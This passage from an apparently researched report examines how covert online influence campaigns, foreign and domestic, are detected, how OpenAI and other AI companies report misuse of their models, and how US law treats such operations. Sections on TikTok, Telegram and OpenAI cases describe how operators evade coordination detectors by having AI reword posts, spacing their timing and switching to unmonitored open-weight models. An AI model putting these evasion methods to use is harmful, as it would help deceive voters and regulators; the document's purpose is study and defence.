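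Posting times are a useful signal because they can reveal that accounts are run from an office, even a domestic one. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) compared covert campaigns on Twitter with ordinary users in the countries they targeted. One campaign was domestic, run by South Korea's secret service to influence the country's 2012 elections. The campaigns posted mostly during office hours, while ordinary users were more active in the evening. But many people post from work, so this pattern is little more than a reason to look closer.

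An investigator who relies mainly on such clues will find more foreign operations than domestic ones, which adds to the selection bias in takedown counts.

### How to compare accounts

Behavioral detection compares accounts with one another. It depends on the assumption, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), that genuine users usually act with some individuality. The common method has five steps:

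1. Record one kind of action for every account, such as the links it shares or the times it posts.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. Link the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
4. Prune the network by removing accounts with few or weak links.
5. Inspect the remaining clusters by hand.

Suppose four accounts share links to five websites, and the table shows how often each account links to each site.

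| Account | National newspaper | Site X | Site Y | Football club | Recipe blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Researchers often measure similarity with the cosine, which is 1 if two accounts share the same sites in the same proportions and 0 if they have no sites in common. On the raw counts, C and D are the most similar pair, at 0.96, ahead of A and B at 0.93, but only because C and D both read a newspaper that everyone reads.

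Weighting solves this problem by making rare sites count for more. A site's weight is the natural logarithm of the number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. All four accounts shared the newspaper, so its weight is ln(4/4), or 0. Two shared Site X, so its weight is ln(4/2), or 0.69.

Multiplying counts by weights gives A scores of 2.77 for Site X and 0.58 for Site Y, and gives B scores of 2.08 and 0.86. The first step in calculating the cosine similarity is to multiply the two accounts' scores for each site and add the results: 2.77 × 2.08 + 0.58 × 0.86 = 6.26. The second is to divide that sum by the length of each account's list of scores, which is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The lengths are 2.83 for A and 2.25 for B, so the similarity is 6.26 / (2.83 × 2.25), or 0.98.

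The similarity is 0.15 between B and C and 0.08 between A and C, and D now has nothing in common with the others. With a threshold of 0.9, the only link is between A and B, so pruning removes C and D.

This calculation doesn't depend on which country anyone is in, but it can't show whether A and B are two fake accounts run by one marketing firm or two neighbors who support the same cause. The inspection in the last step has to determine which.

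Schoch and colleagues used a simpler version, which linked two accounts if they posted or reposted the same message within a minute. On average, it caught 74 percent of the accounts in each campaign. But Twitter had already exposed nearly all of these campaigns, and the method might do worse on ones Twitter missed.

### A search through 1.35 million election videos

TikTok is harder to analyze because most of the content is in the video and sound. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method and applies it to 1.35 million videos about the US election that 362,000 accounts posted between August and October 2024.

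The researchers built a separate network for each of seven behaviors. Five were using the same hashtags in the same order, posting in the same five-minute windows, linking to the same websites, posting near-identical speech, and posting near-identical video. The other two were combining a video with someone else's (a Duet or Stitch) and answering a comment with a video, both TikTok features for responding to people.

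The researchers set strict thresholds. For hashtags and links, they kept only the 2 percent of accounts with the highest centrality, a score that rises when an account has strong links to other well-connected accounts. For speech and video, they linked two accounts only if they had posted matching content in the same second at least twice.

In August, 68 accounts used identical hashtag sequences. Their usernames all began with the name of one presidential candidate, whom the researchers did not identify, and their videos had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices. The September search found 68 different accounts, whose videos showed political footage on one half of the screen and unrelated scenes, such as chocolate-making, on the other, possibly to hide that the videos were copies.

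Another 42 accounts posted motivational messages in what sounded like a candidate's voice. The researchers compared 426 clips with 3,268 genuine recordings and concluded that a substantial portion of the clips were fake.

Several groups of accounts promoted the other candidate. In August, 102 accounts shared the same speech, 67 shared the same video, and 16 linked to a page that offered a free film in exchange for a name and email address. These groups had few accounts in common, so an investigator who checked only one behavior would have missed most of the campaign.

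Some clusters seemed to be commercial. One sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and another copied stock-market videos. A third asked for donations to families in Gaza and used election keywords, possibly to reach more people.

Duets, Stitches and video replies didn't reveal any coordinated networks. The accounts that replied unusually often were partisans who liked to argue, and they showed no sign of shared timing or scripts. Comments didn't help either, since people watching the same popular video tend to write similar things.

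Luceri and colleagues did not identify any operator, so their results don't show which clusters were domestic. They also had no independent list of fake accounts and therefore couldn't measure how many they had missed or wrongly flagged. Accounts named after a candidate were open about whom they supported, and some may have belonged to an enthusiast. The matching was also so strict that a campaign could have escaped the speech search by rewording its scripts and waiting a minute between posts.

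TikTok had removed some of the clusters entirely by the time of the study, including the accounts that shared the film link. But Luceri and colleagues found that many of the suspicious accounts were still active.

### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can also test defenses by buying fake engagement themselves. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga has done this almost every year since 2019. In the latest test, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*) spent €252 on likes, comments, shares and views for 126 of their own test posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts supplied the engagement between September and November 2025.

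In the first 72 hours the sellers delivered 76.5 percent of what StratCom had ordered, down from about 96 percent in 2024. Delivery was fastest on TikTok and Instagram and slowest on VKontakte, a Russian network. StratCom also ordered fake comments on ads it had placed on five of the platforms.

| Platform | Fake ad comments delivered in 72 hours, as a share of the order | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still visible after four weeks |
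|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 340% | 22% | 84% |
| X | about 25% | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 21% | 55% | 56% |
| Facebook | under 1% | 39% | 79% |
| TikTok | 0% | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| VKontakte | not tested | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 55% | 100% |

(StratCom's report gives both figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.)

No platform did well on everything. TikTok blocked every fake ad comment but left almost all the fake accounts in place. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments up. When StratCom gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake activity on those posts but left similar activity on the others.

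StratCom's test is most relevant to campaigns that buy fake engagement in bulk, as High Five may have done for its TikTok channels. The sellers will serve a local politician as readily as a foreign government. On Facebook, for instance, the same fake accounts followed Indian politicians and pages critical of Argentina's president, though StratCom didn't find out who, if anyone, had paid for those follows. StratCom bought engagement only for nonpolitical posts, so its results may not show how platforms treat fake support for a candidate.

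Meta acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and told the UK Parliament that it had found 99.9 percent of them before any user reported them. That is a percentage of the accounts Meta caught, not of all the fake accounts on Facebook, so it is compatible with StratCom's finding that 61 percent of the fake accounts it had paid for on Facebook were still there after five weeks.

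### Accounts that vary their words and timing

Meta claims that behavioral detection still works against operations that use AI, based on the networks in its August 2026 report. All of them used AI, and Meta found them through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which it considers difficult to mask entirely.

Meta's report is good evidence that using AI doesn't make a network undetectable, but we can learn little from it about how many networks Meta misses, because it includes only the ones Meta detected. Meta expects its advantage to be temporary.

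Researchers can estimate how many campaigns a detector misses by hiding their own among real messages. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) did this with data from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each invented campaign had 5 to 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel as cover, along with either one or four posts promoting a fictional claim.

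Each detector's score measures how well it ranked campaign channels above real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Searching for identical text scored 1 when the channels copied one another, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when an AI model reworded each post. Searching for simultaneous posts scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but only 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread the posts over six hours. Searching for shared links worked only if the posts had links. An operator can avoid all three detectors with almost no effort.

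A detector that compared the meaning of posts worked much better. It found every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, including those that wrote half their posts in Russian and half in English. It did poorly on campaigns in which each channel made one vague claim a day. An analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found, on average, at most one that belonged to such a campaign.

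Quiet campaigns reach fewer people, which is a partial success for the defense. But a comment to a regulator or an accusation against an activist doesn't need many readers to be effective.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also hid campaigns among channels simulated by a language model. Even the comparison of meanings scored only about 0.6 in this test, because the simulated channels resembled one another roughly 40 times as much as real ones did. The simulation exaggerates the problem, since a single model wrote everything, but covert networks will be harder to detect if many genuine users let AI write their posts.

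The AI agents in the 2025 simulation synchronized tightly, which suggests that AI accounts may still leave a detectable pattern unless their operator tells them to vary it. But *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) warns that each message may look organic, with the influence visible only in the aggregate. It cites earlier research in which people recognized AI-written text only 50 to 52 percent of the time.

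The company Cyabra, which contributed an analysis to StratCom's report, found that newer fake accounts interact less with one another and comment more under posts by journalists and influencers. The Clemson network already worked this way in 2024. Such accounts form fewer of the dense clusters that many detectors search for.

Platforms have better data than any of these researchers, including device information and logins. Even if an AI model rewords a thousand comments, one office is still controlling a thousand accounts. This is probably the best reason to believe Meta's claim, though outsiders can't check how much platforms catch with this data.

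### Real people also coordinate

Activists share templates, agree on hashtags and post at set times. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate. Researchers have become good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.5 million posts, most of them from the first ten weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They kept only the top 0.001 percent of similarity scores and found 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts. Of the 191 widely amplified posts they checked, 12 were misleading, and all 12 came from three of the groups. The other groups mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The researchers judged whether claims were misleading,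 so their results don't establish which accounts were fake. But a platform that removed all 11 groups for coordinating would probably have silenced many sincere people.

When most accounts are genuine, even a test with a small error rate can flag more real accounts than fake ones. In the US part of their study, Schoch and colleagues caught more than 80 percent of the Russian accounts and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of ordinary users. Suppose a platform applied a test with those rates to a million accounts, of which 1,000 were fake. It would flag 800 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones, so only about 7 percent of the flagged accounts would be fake.

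A detector can look better than it is when it is tested on telling a network apart from random users. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do. Schoch and colleagues ran one such check on a German campaign in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants looked like random users, perhaps because they used their own words and responded to friends rather than to a central instruction. The Romanian volunteers who followed a Telegram channel's directions on videos and hashtags would have been harder to distinguish from a covert network.

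Errors can also fall mainly on one political side. To catch 80 percent of the channels in a quiet campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to wrongly flag about 17 percent of real channels. They wrongly flagged 30 percent of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 27 percent of those aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording during the Iran war, flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels, though there were only eight, so the percentages are rough. Still, channels that repeat the same sources look coordinated, and in domestic politics those channels may belong to one party's most loyal supporters.

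Investigators should treat similarity as a reason to look further and base their conclusions on evidence about identity. The strongest evidence shows that one person or office controls several accounts that claim to be different people. Platforms can often establish this from devices, logins and payments. Outsiders can sometimes find a stolen profile photo, an account that swaps names with another, or an AI error message that the operator forgot to delete. They can also contact the people whose names appear on the messages, which is how the air quality agency in Southern California learned of possible false comments.

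A pseudonym, a locked profile or an AI-written post is not enough to show coordination. Sincere users may have any of these, and someone who writes poorly may want a model's help.

Paid supporters who post under their own names are the hardest case. Their profiles are real, so an identity check finds nothing wrong, and only a contract or payment record can show that somebody hired them. Even payment records may not help, since StratCom paid its sellers in cryptocurrency and could fully trace only four of ten payments. Any operator can hire such people, but a domestic one can do so without sending money across a border or raising suspicion with a foreign accent.

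## What AI companies forbid and whom their reports name

The usage rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI apply to both domestic and foreign operators, but the operations OpenAI has publicly described are mostly foreign. Nine of its reports, from May 2024 to October 2026, contain 30 influence cases: 23 were foreign, 3 were domestic operations in Rwanda, Ghana or the Philippines, and 4 were mixed or of unknown origin. None was clearly run by Americans for a domestic audience.

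### Rules that apply to everyone

Each company publishes a usage policy, a list of things that people may not do with its models.

| Company | Version | Main wording | Must the actor be foreign or a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Bans "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference" | No |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Bans political uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes" | No |
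| Google | December 2024 | Bans impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | No |
| Meta (Llama models) | April 2025 | Bans "false online engagement" and impersonation without consent | No |
| xAI | January 2025 | Sets general duties, such as obeying the law and not harming people | No |

This wording dates from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have revised it since.

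OpenAI explicitly forbids domestic interference, and it also forbids political campaigning in general. Read literally, its rule bars a town council candidate from asking ChatGPT for help with a leaflet. Anthropic had a similar blanket ban on campaign and lobbying content until 2025, when it narrowed the rule to deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. The narrower rule fits influence operations better because it allows most open campaigning.

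Google's impersonation rule protects real individuals, so it may not cover a firm such as Comm&Sense, whose commenters seem to have been invented. Google could still rely on its ban on passing off AI text as human work to deceive. Meta's ban on false engagement describes the Philippine campaign almost exactly. xAI's policy gives the least guidance, because a duty to obey the law does little to restrict covert domestic campaigning where it is legal.

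Under a separate rule, OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT from Russia, China and North Korea, so an operator in one of those countries breaks the rules by logging in, regardless of what they write.

### When thirty slogans become an operation

A party volunteer and a troll farm may send a chatbot the same request, such as one for thirty short comments praising a candidate's health policy. Before Rwanda's 2024 election, for example, a network of accounts on X used the hashtag #ToraKagame24. The official account of the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front, which had over 300,000 followers, also used it repeatedly, according to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024).

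OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that many requests fall into a "gray zone" and could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behavior rather than judging single exchanges.

The best evidence is usually how the text is used afterwards, so investigators search the public internet for ChatGPT's output and look at who posted it. In a case linked to the Russian media network Rybar, a single request produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different accounts. None declared a connection to Rybar, whereas an ordinary copywriter's client would have posted all seven under its own name.

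Operators' plans and instructions also reveal what they are doing. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), users in China uploaded a Facebook strategy that recommended lifelike personas, backup accounts and ways to avoid looking coordinated. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Honest marketing agencies also write plans and progress reports, but they don't need backup identities.

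An AI company can lose track of text once it leaves the chatbot. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that an Iranian operator had apparently rewritten articles before publishing them, and that investigators matched the two versions only by using a model to compare their meaning. Other operators deleted the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate.

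Messages sent through private channels are even harder to trace. OpenAI found users who drafted complaints in English and Vietnamese about independent Vietnamese media, but it couldn't tell whether they had filed any with Facebook or YouTube. Comments sent to a government agency, such as those about clean-heating rules in Southern California, would be just as hard to trace unless the agency published them. This difficulty may matter more for domestic operations, because local companies and activists have more reason to write to local officials than foreign actors do.

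### Thirty cases in nine reports

The count below includes each case study in which people used ChatGPT to try to sway opinion. It excludes scams, hacking, surveillance tools, a gambling-spam network, the Vietnamese complaints and a hoax by a single X account. For the October 2026 report, the count is based on Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

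| OpenAI report | Cases | Foreign | Domestic | Mixed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2024 | 5 | 2 | 1 (Rwanda) | 2 |
| February 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 (Ghana) | 0 |
| June 2025 | 6 | 5 | 1 (Philippines) | 0 |
| October 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
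| Total | 30 | 23 | 3 | 4 |

Russia accounts for 9 of the 23 foreign cases, China for 8, Iran for 5 and an Israeli company for 1. Stop News, apparently the work of a Russian marketing company, appears in two reports, and the Iranian operation Storm-2035 appears in three. Counting each operation once leaves 27 cases and raises the domestic share only from 10 to 11 percent.

The four mixed or unknown cases are harder to classify. One was China's "cyber special operations", which targeted people at home and abroad. In another, operators probably based in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Kazakhstan and Argentina defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A third operation, for which OpenAI gave no origin, criticized the Anti-Corruption Foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

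The fourth, which OpenAI called A2Z, came from the United States. It ran about 150 known accounts, and probably many more, on X and Facebook in languages including Azerbaijani and Spanish. It most often praised the government of Azerbaijan, but it covered so many other subjects that OpenAI suspected it was a commercial business. Some accounts discussed American politics, including one that posed as a liberal and criticized Donald Trump. Of the operations in the table, A2Z comes closest to an American domestic one, though most of its work seems to have been aimed outside the United States.

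Other companies' reports add little on domestic operators. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence-as-a-service business that used Claude models to run more than 100 accounts, and OpenAI later linked it to the actor behind A2Z. Google's January 2025 study of how influence groups used its Gemini models concentrated on groups it already tracked in Iran, China and Russia, so it could not find new domestic ones. Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of the use.

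### Ghana: one published case and 171 other accounts

Before Ghana's presidential election on December 7, 2024, OpenAI banned users who were promoting Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia, the ruling party's candidate, through a fictitious youth movement called Empowering Ghana. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) traces the activity to DigitSol, the marketing firm that Meta also named. The movement's website covered only Ghana but listed a street address in Australia and a phone number that apparently didn't work.

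The case shows what an AI company can add to a platform's evidence. Posts on the movement's Instagram account often had 30 to 32 comments, all favorable to Bawumia, which an outsider might have taken for modest but real support. OpenAI could see that the operators regularly asked ChatGPT for comments in sets of 30, and it sometimes found a whole set under one post, all from a single account. Probably no more than two of the comments on such a post were genuine.

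The Instagram account also listed about 900,000 followers, but 54 percent of them followed a single account about Australian legislation. Empowering Ghana had 1,535 followers on X, where the operators had apparently not bought any. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, as it did the domestic campaigns in Rwanda and the Philippines.

In a separate investigation of the same election, NewsGuard reported on November 12, 2024, that another 171 fake accounts on X were probably using ChatGPT to promote the ruling New Patriotic Party, as Dimitriadis described in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*. The accounts used hashtags such as #Bawumia2024 and called Bawumia's opponent, John Mahama, a liar and a drunk, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI.

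The database notes that OpenAI's October 2024 report apparently didn't mention these accounts, but the report came out before NewsGuard published its findings, so the omission means little. OpenAI's later report on the Ghanaian election also omits the 171 accounts, which is more significant. They could have belonged to the operation OpenAI described, since both networks supported Bawumia, used X and apparently relied on ChatGPT. OpenAI could also have banned a second group of users without describing them, or never found them. Only OpenAI's records could show which happened. NewsGuard's evidence doesn't establish that the operators were in Ghana.

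### Whether the reports have narrowed

OpenAI's stated aims have shifted, but not steadily in one direction. In February and June 2025 it said it wanted to stop authoritarian regimes from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. It then listed covert influence operations as another abuse, regardless of who ran them. In June 2026 it described its task as countering attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to coerce critics, monitor communities or interfere covertly in democratic societies. A marketing firm working for a local politician in a democracy would fall outside that description.

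In August 2026 OpenAI returned to a wider definition that depends on concealment and doesn't require the operators to be foreign. Its usage policy wasn't limited to authoritarian governments either, so the June wording is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to emphasize than of what it allowed.

The format of the reports changed more clearly. Until February 2026, OpenAI usually put unrelated cases in one long report, so a Rwandan commenting network could appear a few pages after Iranian hackers. The influence reports of June, August and October 2026 each had a single theme: Chinese campaigns about American technology, a Russian front institute, and Russian and Iranian false identities. A small domestic campaign has no obvious place in a single-theme report like these.

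The new format may not have caused the absence of domestic cases. The last fully domestic case appeared in June 2025, and the next two reports had none even though they used the old format. The change could also be chance. OpenAI described 3 domestic cases among the 19 up to June 2025 and none among the 11 since. If the earlier rate had continued, a run of 11 without a domestic case would still happen about 15 percent of the time ((16/19)^11 ≈ 0.15).

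### Models that no company monitors

Usage rules are hard to enforce on open-weight models. Meta's policy for Llama forbids fake engagement, but when somebody uses a downloaded copy to produce it, Meta cannot see the requests and has no account to close. If the operator runs the model on a cloud service, the provider might notice something, but it may know little about what its customers generate.

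OpenAI has seen traces of such use. In early 2025 it banned users, probably in China, who were debugging code for a tool to monitor social media. The users claimed the tool had sent reports on protests abroad to Chinese security services. The code referred to a small Llama model and to Ollama, a program for running models locally. OpenAI couldn't tell whether or where the tool was in use, and noticed the code only because the person who wrote it had asked ChatGPT for help.

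Companies can trace operators who move between closed models. OpenAI cut off A2Z in early June 2024, and the accounts OpenAI had identified posted nothing during the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. A2Z had used ChatGPT's underlying models to invent personas, analyze posts and write replies, so one ban disrupted all three. Some accounts returned in late August, and a few of their posts looked AI-written but hadn't come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected A2Z to Anthropic's case because Anthropic had published a detailed account of it.

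The people running the fake conservative accounts on X left no records at OpenAI after they switched to Dolphin. OpenAI's records are therefore weak evidence of how common American domestic operations are, even if its investigators look for them diligently.

Operations like these have little need for the newest models. The network on X needed short partisan replies, which Dolphin could already write in 2024. But convenience still matters. The Chinese operators who attacked American data centers in 2026 used ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were available, and OpenAI said it couldn't determine why.

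### Why foreign cases dominate

Access bans probably make foreign operators easier to recognize. All five operations in the June, August and October 2026 reports reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Domestic operators rarely need to hide where they are.

Access bans may not explain the whole pattern. Many ordinary people in Russia and China presumably use VPNs too, so a hidden location alone is a poor sign of abuse. The bans should also drive some foreign operators to other models, which would lower the foreign share of OpenAI's cases.

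The effect of leads from partners is better documented. Of the five influence cases counted from October 2024, three began with outside information. OpenAI found Stop News through Meta's published findings, Storm-2035 through Microsoft's, and the Rwandan network through researchers at Clemson University. Meta also supplied leads on a Chinese operation in 2025 and a Russian one in Africa in 2026. If OpenAI depends on partners who mostly find foreign operations, its reports will mostly cover foreign operations too. Meta's 2026 reports do.

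The Rwandan lead is evidence that outsiders can correct this bias. Clemson researchers studied both the Rwandan accounts and the American ones on X, but OpenAI published a case study only of the Rwandan ones. This may not be a double standard, because the Americans had stopped relying on OpenAI's models months before Clemson published its findings. OpenAI could still ban the Rwandans, and it did so again when they opened new accounts.

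Severity, at least in the sense of reach, is a weaker explanation. OpenAI rated the Chinese activity in its June 2026 report as Category 1, below all three domestic cases. It published the case anyway because, in its view, Chinese operators were testing arguments against infrastructure that American technological leadership depends on. OpenAI also had its own stake, since it needs data centers and some of the fake accounts accused it of leaking user data. It acknowledged that the wider debate was legitimate and that the campaign had attracted little attention.

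Some foreign operations reached further and would deserve space in any report, whoever ran them. In February 2026, OpenAI rated two of its four influence cases Category 4 because they had placed articles on established news sites in Argentina and several African countries. According to Antoniuk, the Latin American operation in the October report spread some false claims widely enough to draw official denials.

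A sponsor's importance is harder to measure than a campaign's reach. A foreign government has more money and can keep trying for years, so a small test by its contractors may be worth publicizing early. But a ruling party that deceives its own voters may do more damage than a distant state, and all three domestic campaigns in OpenAI's reports supported the people in power. The Rwandan accounts praised the ruling party, the Ghanaian accounts supported the ruling party's candidate, and the Philippine accounts praised the president.

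OpenAI has an obvious political motive to avoid naming Americans, but there is no direct evidence that it acts on it. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to a political group, so OpenAI would draw suspicion if it exposed an American consultancy, whichever party the consultancy had worked for. OpenAI named an Israeli company, STOIC, and the firms behind the Philippine and Ghanaian campaigns, but nobody behind A2Z. It may not have known who was responsible. A2Z used OpenAI's paid interface for software developers, so OpenAI probably had payment details, but these may have been false.

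But OpenAI did disclose A2Z's American origin in October 2024, weeks before the presidential election. In the same report it described banning another user, probably American, over the hoax that the count above excludes. In June 2024 an X account had posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian troll had run out of ChatGPT credits while defending Trump. The post went viral as supposed proof of Russian meddling. OpenAI found that the message was fake and that the account had earlier used ChatGPT to start arguments with strangers about motorcycles, fantasy games and whether the Earth is flat.

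Even without a political motive, OpenAI's selection of cases could also hide domestic operations. By October 2024, it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including hacking operations, and it described its report as a sample. It didn't say which countries the omitted cases came from. They may have included an American consultancy, or no domestic operations at all.

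## What US law allows the government to do

The US government needs a law to act against an influence operation, whereas OpenAI can ban an American customer for breaking its terms of use. No federal law forbids fake accounts as such, and the government's broadest powers over influence operations apply only when there is a foreign link. When officials have penalized domestic operators, they have relied mostly on rules against specific acts, such as faking a caller ID.

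### Powers that need a foreign link

The Justice Department pursues foreign influence operations under money laundering law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, as The Regulatory Review explains. Its July 2024 action against the Russian bot farm didn't depend on the fake personas. Russia's security service was under sanctions, so its use of internet domains from an American company was illegal, and so were the payments for them. An American who had bought the same domains and run the same 968 accounts would have broken neither law.

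The other main powers also depend on a foreign link.

| Power | What it does | How it can reach an American |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign election spending | Stops foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, from spending money on US elections | By helping a foreigner break the ban |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Makes people who do political or publicity work for a foreign client register and label their material | By working for such a client |
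| Sanctions under IEEPA | Freeze the assets of listed people and ban dealings with them | By dealing with someone on the list |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance | Lets agencies collect private messages without an ordinary criminal warrant | By acting for a foreign power, if a court finds probable cause |

An American consultant can fall under any of these, but only because of a client or contact abroad. Much therefore depends on who is paying, which investigators often can't find out. A2Z, an American operation, praised Azerbaijan's government. Its operators may have had to register as foreign agents if a foreign government was among their clients, but they had no such duty if all the clients were American.

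The risk of criminal prosecution under FARA has also fallen. In a memo of February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under it only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. Civil enforcement is still possible.

Courts let Congress restrict foreigners' political activity in ways it can't restrict citizens'. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers supporting President Obama's re-election. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court ruled that Congress could forbid both, because the government may exclude foreign citizens from democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling without writing an opinion. That reasoning doesn't apply to Americans, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit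 spending on independent political advocacy, even by corporations.

The *Bluman* court also read the spending ban to cover support for or opposition to candidates but not advocacy on issues, so the Chinese accounts that criticized American data centers in 2026 probably didn't break it.

Intelligence agencies face the tightest limits at home. They may collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, but they may not target Americans that way. They also may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of speech that the First Amendment protects. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act after learning that the government had run covert campaigns against its own citizens. In one of these, COINTELPRO, the FBI forged letters and planted newspaper stories between 1956 and 1971 to discredit civil rights leaders, communists and opponents of the Vietnam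 War.

### Anonymous leaflets and a false medal

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some under her own name and others signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law that required campaign literature to name the person responsible for it. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law violated the First Amendment. The majority held that Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly, but could not ban anonymous campaign literature in general to prevent them.

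The ruling has limits because McIntyre acted independently, spent modest sums of her own money and wrote about a ballot issue. The Court distinguished her case from laws on money spent for candidates. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make the sponsors of certain election ads name themselves and report their spending. Congress can therefore require sponsors to put their names on such ads, but it can't require everyone who expresses a political opinion to identify themselves.

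The other main case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), is about lying. Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under the Stolen Valor Act. The Supreme Court struck down the act 6–3, without a majority opinion. Four justices wrote that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Two others applied a less demanding test and concluded that Congress could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. All six accepted that the government may punish lies in settings such as fraud, perjury and defamation. In 2013 Congress passed a new version that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

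Neither case decides whether one person may pose as several hundred. The operators of the 686 fake conservatives on X could argue that their pseudonymous posts are a modern version of McIntyre's leaflet, which also implied that a group had written it. Prosecutors could reply that the operators made a false statement of fact by implying that 686 people held these opinions. But after *Alvarez* they would probably have to point to a concrete harm or a material gain, and it's hard to say how a fake reply harms its reader.

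The harm is clearer when operators use real people's names. In 2021 the New York attorney general settled with three marketing firms that had helped send a federal regulator millions of comments against internet rules. The firms were supposed to recruit real supporters but had made up many people's consent. They paid more than $4 million under state law against fraud and deceptive business practices. California prosecutors could try a similar approach if they find that someone misused residents' names to oppose the clean-heating rules.

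### The cloned voice of President Biden

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that the call used the president's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". The call urged Democrats to "save" their vote for November, though voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent local Democrat.

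Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, but the Phillips campaign denied involvement. Kramer told jurors he had wanted to warn people about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The League of Women Voters, which sued him, said he took 36 hours to create and send the message.

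The government could enforce federal telephone rules against the calls. The Truth in Caller ID Act bans displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million for the false number. Phone companies have to vouch for their callers' right to use a number, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million because it had given them the highest level of trust. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls with artificial voices unless the recipient has agreed to them. The FCC ruled within three weeks of the primary that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

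These rules apply regardless of the caller's nationality. They aren't completely neutral about content, since the FCC had to show that Kramer intended harm, and its evidence was what the message told voters. But they apply to a narrow act that has little to do with expressing an opinion.

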